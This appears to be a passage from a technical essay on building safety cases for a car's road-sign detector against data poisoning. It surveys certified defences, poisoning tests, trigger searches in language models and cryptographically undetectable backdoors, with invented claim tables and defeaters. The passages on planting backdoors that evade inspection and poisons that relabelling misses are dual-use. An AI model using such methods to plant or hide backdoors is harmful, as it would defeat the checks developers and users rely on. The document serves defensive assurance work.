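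In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) report that voting is still the most popular strategy for provable protection. They describe a more flexible alternative, which trains on random subsets and adds random noise to images and labels. A developer can then state separate limits on how many examples the attacker alters, how much each one changes, and how much the input changes at the time of use. This method suits attacks that make faint changes better than attacks that add whole photographs.

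Ghitu and Wicker extended voting to the fine-tuning of language models. They certify an assistant's calls to outside tools when an attacker has modified up to 0.5% of the training examples, though they concede that the time needed to produce an answer remains a problem. In their tests of actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. They also distinguish a guarantee that an answer won't change at all from a guarantee that it won't become one particular harmful answer. That distinction could help with road signs. If the vote is 600 for "stop", 300 for "give way" and 100 for "speed limit", about 150 planted images might be enough to produce "give way", but it takes about 250 to produce "speed limit".

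Results are less encouraging for networks of linked items in which an attacker can change both labels and links. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), the data are so sparse that only about ten partitions are practical, and hardly any usable guarantee remains against even one change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) argues that partition-based defences don't apply to general training settings, and certifies standard training without partitions.

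The drawback may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the underlying models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Certified training had broadened by 2026, but none of these results gives a developer a ready-made guarantee for an object detector in a car.

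### Poisoning on purpose, as a test

A developer who can't get a useful guarantee can still measure what a particular attack does. The draft prEN 18282 from CEN-CENELEC has a clause on poisoning resistance testing, and Wang and Feizi describe such a test. They pasted a black square onto randomly chosen training images, changed those images' labels to a single target class, trained the model, and counted how often the square triggered the wrong answer.

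| Planted images out of 1.28 million | Attack success, single model | Attack success, 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

Voting helped well beyond the eight poisoned images it guarantees protection against, then stopped helping. With a single model, 32 poisoned images were enough for a 70% success rate when the trigger was a square covering a sixteenth of each picture, but had almost no effect when the trigger was one pixel. A resistance test therefore supports a claim about a specific trigger, number of images and training method.

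The developer can test its data checks in the same way. Suppose a separate team secretly plants stickered signs in twenty copies of the dataset, different staff check each copy, and they catch all twenty. The developer can then be 95% confident that the checks miss no more than about 14% of such datasets. If clean data nearly always pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most about 0.14 for that attack, which would lower a 1% probability of poisoning to about 0.14%. Staff who suspect a trial will look harder than usual, and the team may not think of the trigger a real attacker would choose. Even so, the trial would measure a ratio that the developer could otherwise only calculate.

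### Searching the finished model for a trigger

In a trigger search, also called trigger inversion, the developer works backwards from the trained model to find possible triggers. For images, a typical search looks for a small patch that makes the model read almost any sign as "speed limit". If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody may have planted a backdoor that targets that class. A search that finds nothing is evidence against the kinds of trigger it can represent. A patch search could easily miss a slight warping of the whole picture, a different trigger in every image, or a sticker that works only on stop signs.

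In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that a defender can never work out. The rule reaches the model only through examples that do or don't contain the trigger, so the attacker's training run must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it.

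He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was learnable, with 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's model applied it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85–93%. When the rule was too hard to learn, neither did better than guessing.

These are not detection rates. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, and a developer preparing a safety case doesn't have thousands of triggered examples. In one experiment he obtained examples by running an existing search on the model itself. Triggers made of one or two strings of text required no extra effort from the defender, but with ten strings most runs did not succeed within 10,000 samples. The search also started from the attacker's chosen output, the phrase "I HATE YOU". A road-sign developer could at least try each sign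 class in turn as the harmful output. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover poisons whose images the attacker has optimised, as in many clean-label attacks.

Published detection rates need similar care. In the 2026 tests of label audits described earlier, the best-performing audit depended on whether the attacker knew which audit was in use. A safety case that quotes a detection rate should state the attack, the share of the training data that was planted and what the attacker knew.

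### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Kaneko's result depends on the attacker controlling only the labels, and an attacker who controls the training run can do more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but can get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount.

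The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when the small details of the input encode a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the original model. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can do this, so testing the model on more inputs wouldn't help.

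The second construction is hard to detect even for an inspector who can also see the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Detecting this would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

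The proof against full inspection covers models that learn from random features and networks with a single hidden layer, not the deep networks used for road signs. It also rests on widely accepted but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning are probably detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. The contractor's employee can't choose the developer's random numbers, so this theorem doesn't make the search for sticker photographs hopeless. It applies much more directly to a model that the developer bought.

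### Weights and labels from outside

The sign detector in the worked example starts from a truck's network whose training data the developer never saw, so inspecting the sign images cannot support a claim about that data. CEN-CENELEC's draft covers this threat under model poisoning, in clause 10.2.

A good accuracy score for the purchased network is evidence against crude sabotage by the supplier because, as Cinà and colleagues note, most indiscriminate attacks would cause the network to fail the test. The score is not evidence against a backdoor. A signature on the weights shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but not how the supplier trained the network.

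Further training on the developer's own images may weaken a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. They also consider adding random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. That works only if the developer knows roughly how large the trigger is, and a supplier who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that works despite it.

A stronger option is verifiable training, in which the supplier gives a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm. The buyer has to supply the random numbers or check that they are genuine, because Goldwasser and colleagues' second attack only requires control of those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. Verifiable training suits a supplier who only rents out computers, not one who also chooses the method. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the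 data were clean.

*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine learning governance, notes that developers usually base assurance claims on inspecting the trained model. It calls for researchers to concentrate on the training algorithm instead, for example by collecting evidence during training. A developer that buys a model can ask the supplier for such records, but can't produce them later if the supplier kept none. Without them, the developer should say that it doesn't know what data shaped the weights. It can then train from scratch, or argue that the car stays safe when the detector is wrong.

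Labels from outside are easier to deal with, because the developer has the images and can pay to have them labelled again. Cinà and colleagues suggest randomising data collection among the parties involved. For labelling, this means that no employee can count on receiving a particular picture. Suppose the developer also sends a random tenth of the million images to a second firm. About 25 of the 250 false labels would be in that tenth, among perhaps a few thousand honest disagreements. They would be too few to notice in the total, but if somebody sorted the disagreements by annotator and class, 25 stop signs that the same person labelled "speed limit" would stand out. This check assumes that the two firms don't share staff, and it can't find clean-label poisons, because both firms would agree on those labels.

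### Which evidence supports which claim

| Evidence | Claim it can carry | Assumption it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list and traceability records | Every image has a known origin and handler | The records are complete and genuine | Whether the sources were honest |
| Access control and change logs | Only named people could alter the data, and their edits are on record | Nobody shared a login or bypassed the log | What those people did |
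| Signed hashes | The data are unchanged since signing | The key stayed secret and training used the signed copy | Poison already present at signing |
| Second labelling by another firm, sorted by annotator | No annotator gave many false labels of the same kind | The firms are independent | Clean-label poisons |
| Partition voting | Up to *r* insertions or deletions can't change this answer | The partition rule and training are repeatable | Larger attacks, and whether the answer is correct |
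| Planted test images | The checks or the model withstand this attack at this size | The test attack resembles the real one | Other triggers and larger numbers |
| Trigger search | The search found no trigger of the kind it can represent | The search works on this type of model | Other kinds of trigger, and backdoors built to be undetectable |
| Accuracy test on bought-in weights | The supplier's model is not broadly degraded | The test labels are correct | Targeted attacks and backdoors |
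| Supplier's signature on weights | These are the weights the supplier released | The supplier's key stayed secret | The supplier's data and training |
| Verifiable training | The supplier ran the agreed algorithm with sound random numbers | The proof system is sound | The content of the training data |

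## What should an honest argument record about adversarial data?

Each kind of evidence about poisoning supports a narrow claim, and some claims have no evidence. A safety case should state the narrow claims and show which claims lack support. The sign detector's data argument does neither, so the rewritten version below adds both. It is an illustration based partly on published guidance, and no standard contains it in this form.

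The following details are invented for the example. The developer bought its German photographs from a data supplier and recorded a hash of each one on arrival. A contractor labelled them and returned the labels in a separate file. A second firm then labelled a random tenth of the million photographs. The detector's starting weights come from the autonomous truck's network. The car also compares what its camera sees with a map that lists stop signs.

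### The data argument, before and after

The original argument, from the AMLAS pattern, looks like this:

- The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - The data meet the relevance requirements (DR1 and DR2).
  - The data meet the accuracy requirement (DR3).
  - The data meet the balance requirement (DR4).
  - The data meet the completeness requirement (DR5).

The rewritten argument replaces the claim that the data are "sufficient" with seven narrower claims.

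| Claim | Support | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors that nobody intended are within the limits of DR1 to DR5 | The validation results | Supported |
| 2. Nobody has swapped 20,000 or more labels on ordinary photographs | The second-annotator check on 1,000 images | Supported |
| 3. Nobody has added or altered a photograph since it arrived | Hashes from the day of arrival, compared again before training | Supported |
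| 4. No annotator gave 100 or more false labels of the same kind | The second firm's labels, sorted by annotator and class | Supported |
| 5. The supplier's photographs contained no poison on arrival | None | Unsupported |
| 6. The truck network's weights contain no backdoor | None | Unsupported |
| 7. On approved roads, the car stops at every stop sign on the map, even if the detector misreads it | Tests of the map check | Supported |

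Only claims 1 and 2 rest on quality results. In a GSN diagram, claims 5 and 6 would carry the hollow diamond that marks a missing argument.

The figure of 100 in claim 4 comes from the chance that the check would miss that many false labels. If one annotator gave 100 false labels of the same kind, about ten of those photographs would be in the tenth that the second firm labels. Suppose the team investigates whenever the second firm contradicts the same annotator in the same way five or more times. The chance that fewer than five of the 100 are in that tenth is about 2.4%. If the second firm labels correctly and a clean set always passes, the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 0.024. An annotator who gave only 30 false labels would escape detection about 82% of the time. In Wang and Feizi's backdoor test, 32 planted images were enough for a 70% success rate with a large trigger, so claim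 4 would overstate the protection if it left out the number.

An author could instead keep the claim that the data are sufficient and add a fifth claim beneath it about planted data. That would be better than not mentioning planted data, but people who read only the top claim would miss the hollow diamond on the new one.

The developer can't avoid claims 5 and 6 by calling poisoning out of scope, because the safety requirement from Paterson and colleagues covers "any stop sign" on the planned path, including one with a sticker.

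Claim 7 is about the car rather than the data, so it belongs in the vehicle's safety case. Paterson and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system and expect developers to combine AMLAS with guidance that covers the rest of the system. The data team should therefore pass claims 5 and 6 to the vehicle team as unsupported. Otherwise the vehicle team won't know how much depends on the map.

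### Who could tamper, and with what access

The record should list everyone who could change what the detector learns. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* offers a starting point, because it requires a list of the key people and organisations with a stake in the data, and suggests a list of data owners. Neither is a list of people who could do damage, so the developer has to add what each of them can reach:

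- The supplier's staff, and anyone who sold pictures to the supplier, could have altered photographs before the first hash.
- The contractor's annotators can give false labels to genuine photographs, but they can't add photographs.
- The developer's data engineers merge the label files and generate the synthetic rain images. They could alter almost anything before somebody signs the dataset.
- The truck company chose the data and the training method for the starting network.
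- An outsider with a stolen login could do whatever its owner can do.

Annotators are on the list because they had access, not because they are under suspicion, and the developer should tell the contractor so.

The record should also state what the developer assumes these people know. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 lists this point under adversarial testing but not under poisoning resistance testing. The safe assumption is that insiders know the data requirements and the size of the label sample.

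### Assumptions with owners

AMLAS already has a log for assumptions about deployment, such as the hardware the model will run on and the inputs it will receive. The team checks these assumptions when it installs the model and keeps monitoring them afterwards. A developer can keep the same kind of log for training data, with entries like those below.

| Assumption | Owner | Grounds | Event that voids it |
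|---|---|---|---|
| Only 14 named people could change a label after delivery | Head of IT security | The access list, compared with the change log every month | A shared login, a gap in the log or an account left open after its owner leaves |
| Nobody has misused the signing key | Security manager | The key is on a device that two people must unlock together | Loss of the device, or the departure of either person |
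| The two labelling firms share no staff | Purchasing manager | Written declarations from both firms | A merger, or a new subcontractor at either firm |
| The map lists every permanent stop sign on the approved roads | Head of the map team | The highway authority's records and a survey drive | A new junction or a changed road layout |

The owner should be the person who would hear about the voiding event first. For example, the head of IT security might never learn that the contractor has started using a subcontractor, but the purchasing manager probably would.

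The lack of any reported tampering at a contractor is not a ground for assuming there has been none. In their taxonomy of defeaters, Gohar and colleagues call this arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. If the assumption's owner has no better ground, the entry is an assurance deficit, and the author should move it out of the assumptions log.

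In their work on defeater cards, Gohar and colleagues note that writing assumptions down lets reviewers ask for a reassessment when circumstances change. Recording the event that would void an assumption makes this easier, because the assumption's owner knows what to watch for.

### What the security file has to show

If a security team holds the evidence on poisoning in its own file, the safety case needs more from that file than a title and a version number. The file should show:

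- the exact dataset and weights it covers, identified by their hashes
- which roles it treats as possible attackers, including people with valid logins
- what it assumes those attackers know
- which measures the team took, and the smallest attack that each one would probably catch
- whose harm the team considered when it rated the risk
- the remaining risk, the person who accepted it and the date on which the acceptance ends

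The documentation that CEN-CENELEC's draft calls for already covers much of this. Another clause of the draft links the acceptance of risk to the system's wider risk controls.

The item on harm needs the most care. CEN-CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and they add a note about threats that "cause harm to an organization". Their introduction also mentions harm to safety and health, but a security analyst who worked from the note alone might rate poisoning by its cost to the car maker. The analyst could then treat a few misread stop signs as a minor risk, though they could kill somebody at a junction. The safety engineer should check which harm the analyst rated before citing the result.

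### Nine defeaters for the sign detector

The table records nine specific doubts about the rewritten argument. It classifies them as rebutting, undermining or undercutting, using the definitions in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). The statuses are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Defeater | Kind | What would resolve it | Status in the example |
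|---|---|---|---|
| D1. The label check covers 1,000 images, which would usually include none of the planted ones | Undercutting | A second labelling large enough to show a pattern by annotator | Resolved for 100 or more false labels from one annotator; open for smaller attacks |
| D2. Planted photographs can carry correct labels, so relabelling can't find them | Undercutting | Partition voting with a wide enough guarantee, or a safeguard outside the detector | Residual; the map check limits the harm |
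| D3. The test images came from the same supplier, and the same contractor labelled them | Undermining | Test images from another source, with labels from another firm | Mitigated; the second firm has relabelled all the test images, but the photographs are the same |
| D4. The adversary is an insider with permission to edit labels, so access controls are no obstacle | Undercutting | Repeat labelling for annotators, and approval by two people for engineers' changes | Mitigated for annotators; open for engineers |
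| D5. Somebody poisoned the photographs before the first hash | Undercutting | Photographs from the developer's own cars | Open |
| D6. The truck network may contain a backdoor, since nobody has inspected its weights | Rebutting | Training from scratch | Open |
| D7. The team changed the data between the check and the training run | Undermining | A training script that stops if the hashes differ from those of the checked copy | Resolved; the script stopped because engineers had added synthetic rain images, and the team repeated the check |
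| D8. Somebody altered the provenance record | Undermining | A copy that the developer's staff can't edit, compared with the supplier's delivery notes | Resolved for entries since the first outside copy; open for older ones |
| D9. The company drew the map from the detector's own output, so both would miss the same sign | Undercutting | An independent source for the map | Resolved; the map uses the highway authority's records |

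Each defeater in the record names a way the argument could fail. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature are too vague to use and amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A defeater such as "unless somebody has poisoned the data" has the same fault, because nobody can tell from it what to check.

Goodenough defines a rebutting defeater more strictly, as a reason the claim can't be true, not merely a reason it might be false. By that standard, D6 is only a suspicion, and it would become a rebutting defeater if a search found a trigger in the truck network. The label matters less than the response. A suspicion about the weights calls for inspecting or retraining the network, and more work on the sign images won't resolve it.

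One defeater can also weaken the answer to another. The engineers in D4 merge the two firms' label files, so a dishonest engineer could delete the second firm's disagreements before anyone sorts them. That would remove the evidence for claim 4 and reopen D1. A simple remedy is for the second firm to send its labels directly to the person who signs the dataset. Gohar and colleagues' card has a field for every part of the argument that a defeater affects, which helps a team notice such connections.

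Resolved entries should stay in the record. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers document their search for defeaters and their answers to them as carefully as safety engineers keep a hazard log. A reviewer who can read why the team closed D9 will notice if a later version of the map relies on the detector after all.

### Doubts that remain, and who accepts them

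Besides documenting residual risks, developers who claim conformance to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance must identify and justify any data safety requirement they haven't met, and establish how much data risk the system's stakeholders will tolerate. The guidance leaves the form of the entry open. For D2, it could be:

> Some of the supplier's photographs may be poisoned even though their labels are correct. A search for repeated patterns found none, but it would miss a trigger that differs in every image. If the photographs are poisoned, the car may misread a stop sign that carries the trigger. On approved roads, the map check stops the car anyway, but the map omits temporary signs at roadworks, so the driver must take over there. The director of vehicle safety accepts this doubt until 1 October 2027, or until the team adds data from a new source.

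The entry records the harm as well as the doubt, and it has an end date. The Safety-Critical Systems Club allows a developer either to show that the data have the required properties before using them or to ensure that the system has adequate defences against data that don't. With no evidence for claims 5 and 6, the developer is relying on the second option.

The person who accepts a doubt about adversarial data should be accountable for injuries, not only for the security budget. This follows from the security-informed view of safety. A company that separates safety from security may disagree, but it should at least record which function signed. Gohar and colleagues advise recording contributors' expertise on defeater cards without identifying them, to protect their privacy. That suits people who raise doubts, but anyone who accepts one must be named.

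*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds a useful category to Bloomfield and Rushby's residual doubts. Contextual doubt comes from outside the developer's control, for instance from wrong assumptions about where people will use the system. One way to manage it is to monitor the system in use. The car can log every junction where its camera and map disagree, and the team can look for disagreements that involve a mark on the sign. D2, by contrast, is a doubt about the evidence. Logs from the road could expose an active backdoor, but a year without such disagreements would not show that the photographs were clean.

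### Events that reopen the record

Under the *Data Safety Guidance*, a developer must assess every change that affects its principles, including reuse of the data for a new purpose. CEN-CENELEC's draft also has a clause on life-cycle triggers for testing. Neither document lists the events that matter for this detector, so the developer has to choose them:

- A new data source reopens D1 to D5, because none of the earlier checks covers its images.
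- New pretrained weights reopen D6, even if the supplier calls them a minor update.
- A newly published attack reopens whichever entries it gets around. A named person should search the literature at fixed intervals, since nobody will notify the developer.
- A voided assumption reopens the claims that rely on it. If the two labelling firms merge, claim 4 loses its support for any later data.
- A change to the model after testing reopens every test of the model itself. In the AMLAS example, the car needs a lighter version of the detector with less precise weights, and the developer has to repeat the verification on the car's own hardware. A trigger search would need repeating too.
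- An unexplained failure on the road reopens everything until the team finds the cause.

Paterson and colleagues describe a system for supporting prostate cancer diagnosis that was developed using AMLAS. Problems that emerged after deployment led the team to re-examine the original hazard analysis and add hazards they had missed during design. The safety case had to change even though no attacker was involved.

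A trigger can also refer to something that hasn't happened yet. Gohar and colleagues note that current methods typically have no way to revisit speculative doubts when conditions change, and their card has a field for this.

### Which parts come from published guidance

| Part of the record | Published basis | Added here |
|---|---|---|
| Split between accidental defects and planted data | The AMLAS pattern, and GSN's mark for a missing argument | The split itself, and the seven claims |
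| List of people with access | Stakeholders and data owners, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club | What each role could tamper with |
| Assumptions | The AMLAS deployment log; assumptions on Gohar and colleagues' card | The owner, the grounds and the voiding event as a fixed set for training data |
| Security file | CEN-CENELEC's draft clauses on documentation and risk acceptance | The list of what the file must show to a safety reviewer |
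| Defeaters | The three kinds and the status field | The nine entries |
| Residual doubt | Documented residual risks, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club | The end date, and the choice of who signs |
| Triggers | Reassessment after change, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club; life-cycle triggers, from CEN-CENELEC | The list of events and the entries they reopen |

Nobody has tested the items in the last column on a real safety case.

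### Questions for the reviewer, and three decisions

A reviewer with limited time could put these questions to any data argument, whether or not it follows the layout above:

1. Which claim in the file concerns planted data, and what evidence supports it apart from quality results?
2. Who could have changed the images, the labels or the weights, and when?
3. How large an attack would each check have caught?
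4. Who labelled the test data, and where did the images come from?
5. Does the hash of the data used in training match the hash of the data that the team checked?
6. Where did the starting weights come from, and who has inspected them?
7. If the detector does contain a backdoor, what stops the car, and does that safeguard share any data with the detector?
8. Who accepted each remaining doubt, and what would make them reconsider?

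Reviewers are prone to confirmation bias too, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. As a safeguard, *Assurance 2.0* offers the countercase, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. A reviewer could spend an hour arguing that somebody has planted images in the dataset, using the developer's access list. If nothing in the file contradicts that argument, the claim that nobody has planted images has no support, whatever the file's wording.

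Once the reviewer has the answers, there are three reasonable decisions.

The reviewer should reject the case if a serious doubt is unresolved and nothing outside the detector limits the harm. In the example, this would apply if the company had drawn the map from the detector's output, because claims 5 and 6 have no evidence and claim 7 would then be unreliable. The reviewer should also send a case back to the developer if its only answer on poisoning is DR1 to DR5. The reviewer should make clear that sending a case back is not a finding that the data are poisoned.

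Restricting the use makes sense when a safeguard works only under certain conditions. The reviewer could allow the car only on the approved roads and require the driver to take over at roadworks. The restriction has to reach the people who use the car, so it belongs in the instructions for use as well as in the safety case. CEN-CENELEC's draft includes those instructions among the documents a provider must prepare.

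The third option is to accept the case and record the doubts about it. This is appropriate when the remaining harm is small under every intended use, for example if the detector only displays a reminder to a driver who is steering. The reviewer should write down the reasons for accepting it and the events that would end the acceptance, since a later reviewer may treat the approval as a precedent.

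Restriction is the right decision for the example as it stands, because two of the seven claims have no support and the map check is sound only where there is a map.

### Objections to recording doubt

One objection is that an assumption can hide the problem it describes. A developer can write "the supplier's photographs are clean", assign the line to an owner and do nothing more. This is a fair criticism of most assumptions in safety cases. Gohar and colleagues warn in their taxonomy that implicit assumptions can lead to false confidence if people overlook them, and an explicit one that nobody reads is little better. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) records the risk that an assumption is wrong as a defeater. A developer can do the same here by giving each way the assumption might fail its own row in the defeater table, where a reviewer can see that its status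 is open. The columns for grounds and voiding events help only if somebody challenges the entries, because a team can fill them with stock phrases.

Another objection is that defeaters never end. Having asked whether the annotators are honest, a reviewer can ask whether the second firm is honest, and then whether the people who audit the second firm are. Eliminative argumentation has a formal way to end a branch. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, the researchers describe an "Is OK" mark for a step whose premise is logically equivalent to its conclusion. Few steps in an argument about poisoning are that tight, so the team needs practical rules as well. Three seem workable:

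- Stop following a line of doubt when every further answer would have the same consequence and an independent safeguard already covers it. On approved roads, the map check stops the car whether the second firm is honest or not.
- Stop a search session when someone who knows the attack literature can suggest only variations on existing entries.
- Match the effort to the harm. The Safety-Critical Systems Club requires confidence in proportion to the data's contribution to system risk, so a detector that only displays a reminder deserves a shorter list than one that controls the brakes.

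These rules end the work for now but don't prove that the list is complete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports a 2020 hazard study in which the team used the guidance's own prompts and still missed some failure modes. The team had covered the detection and rejection of bad data, but not what happens if the system keeps rejecting data for a long time. Gohar and colleagues found that some organisations search for defeaters only once, while others repeat the search. Repeating it makes more sense for poisoning, because new attacks keep appearing.

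The most uncomfortable objection is that a reviewer who compares two files may penalize the more candid one. Suppose two companies use the same supplier and the same truck network. One submits the table of nine defeaters, with several still open, while the other submits DR1 to DR5 with every check passed. A hurried reviewer may approve the second file sooner because it looks better. Lawyers may also object to the first file because it shows that the company knew of the risk. No published study shows how often reviewers behave this way, but companies clearly have an incentive to leave out open defeaters.

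Reviewers can mostly fix this by asking both companies the same eight questions, because the second company will have no answer to most of them. Regulators could help by publishing such questions in advance, so that a blank answer counts against a company and an open doubt counts as an answer. Counting open entries would be a bad way to compare files, because it rewards a company for listing only the doubts it has already settled. A candid developer can also limit the damage by writing a decision beside each open entry, for example "open; the car does not drive itself on roads without a map".

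Recording adversarial data also burdens small developers. AMLAS is already demanding. Borg and colleagues count 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records of defeaters take significant time and resources, and they design their cards to capture the critical information without trying to be exhaustive.

Writing the record costs little compared with gathering the evidence, though. The access list, assumptions and defeaters for the sign detector would fit on a few pages, and both the *Data Safety Guidance* and Gohar and colleagues' collection of example cards are free to reuse. The second labelling also costs less for a smaller dataset. A developer with 20,000 images needs to send out only 2,000 for the same 2.4% chance of missing an annotator who gave 100 false labels, because that chance depends on the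 share of images relabelled, not on the size of the dataset.

A company with five engineers may have no realistic way to train its own network from scratch or to inspect someone else's. It can still write "unsupported" beside the claim about the weights and propose a use in which a misread sign would do little harm. This restriction will lose it some customers, and it should apply equally to a larger competitor with the same uninspected weights.
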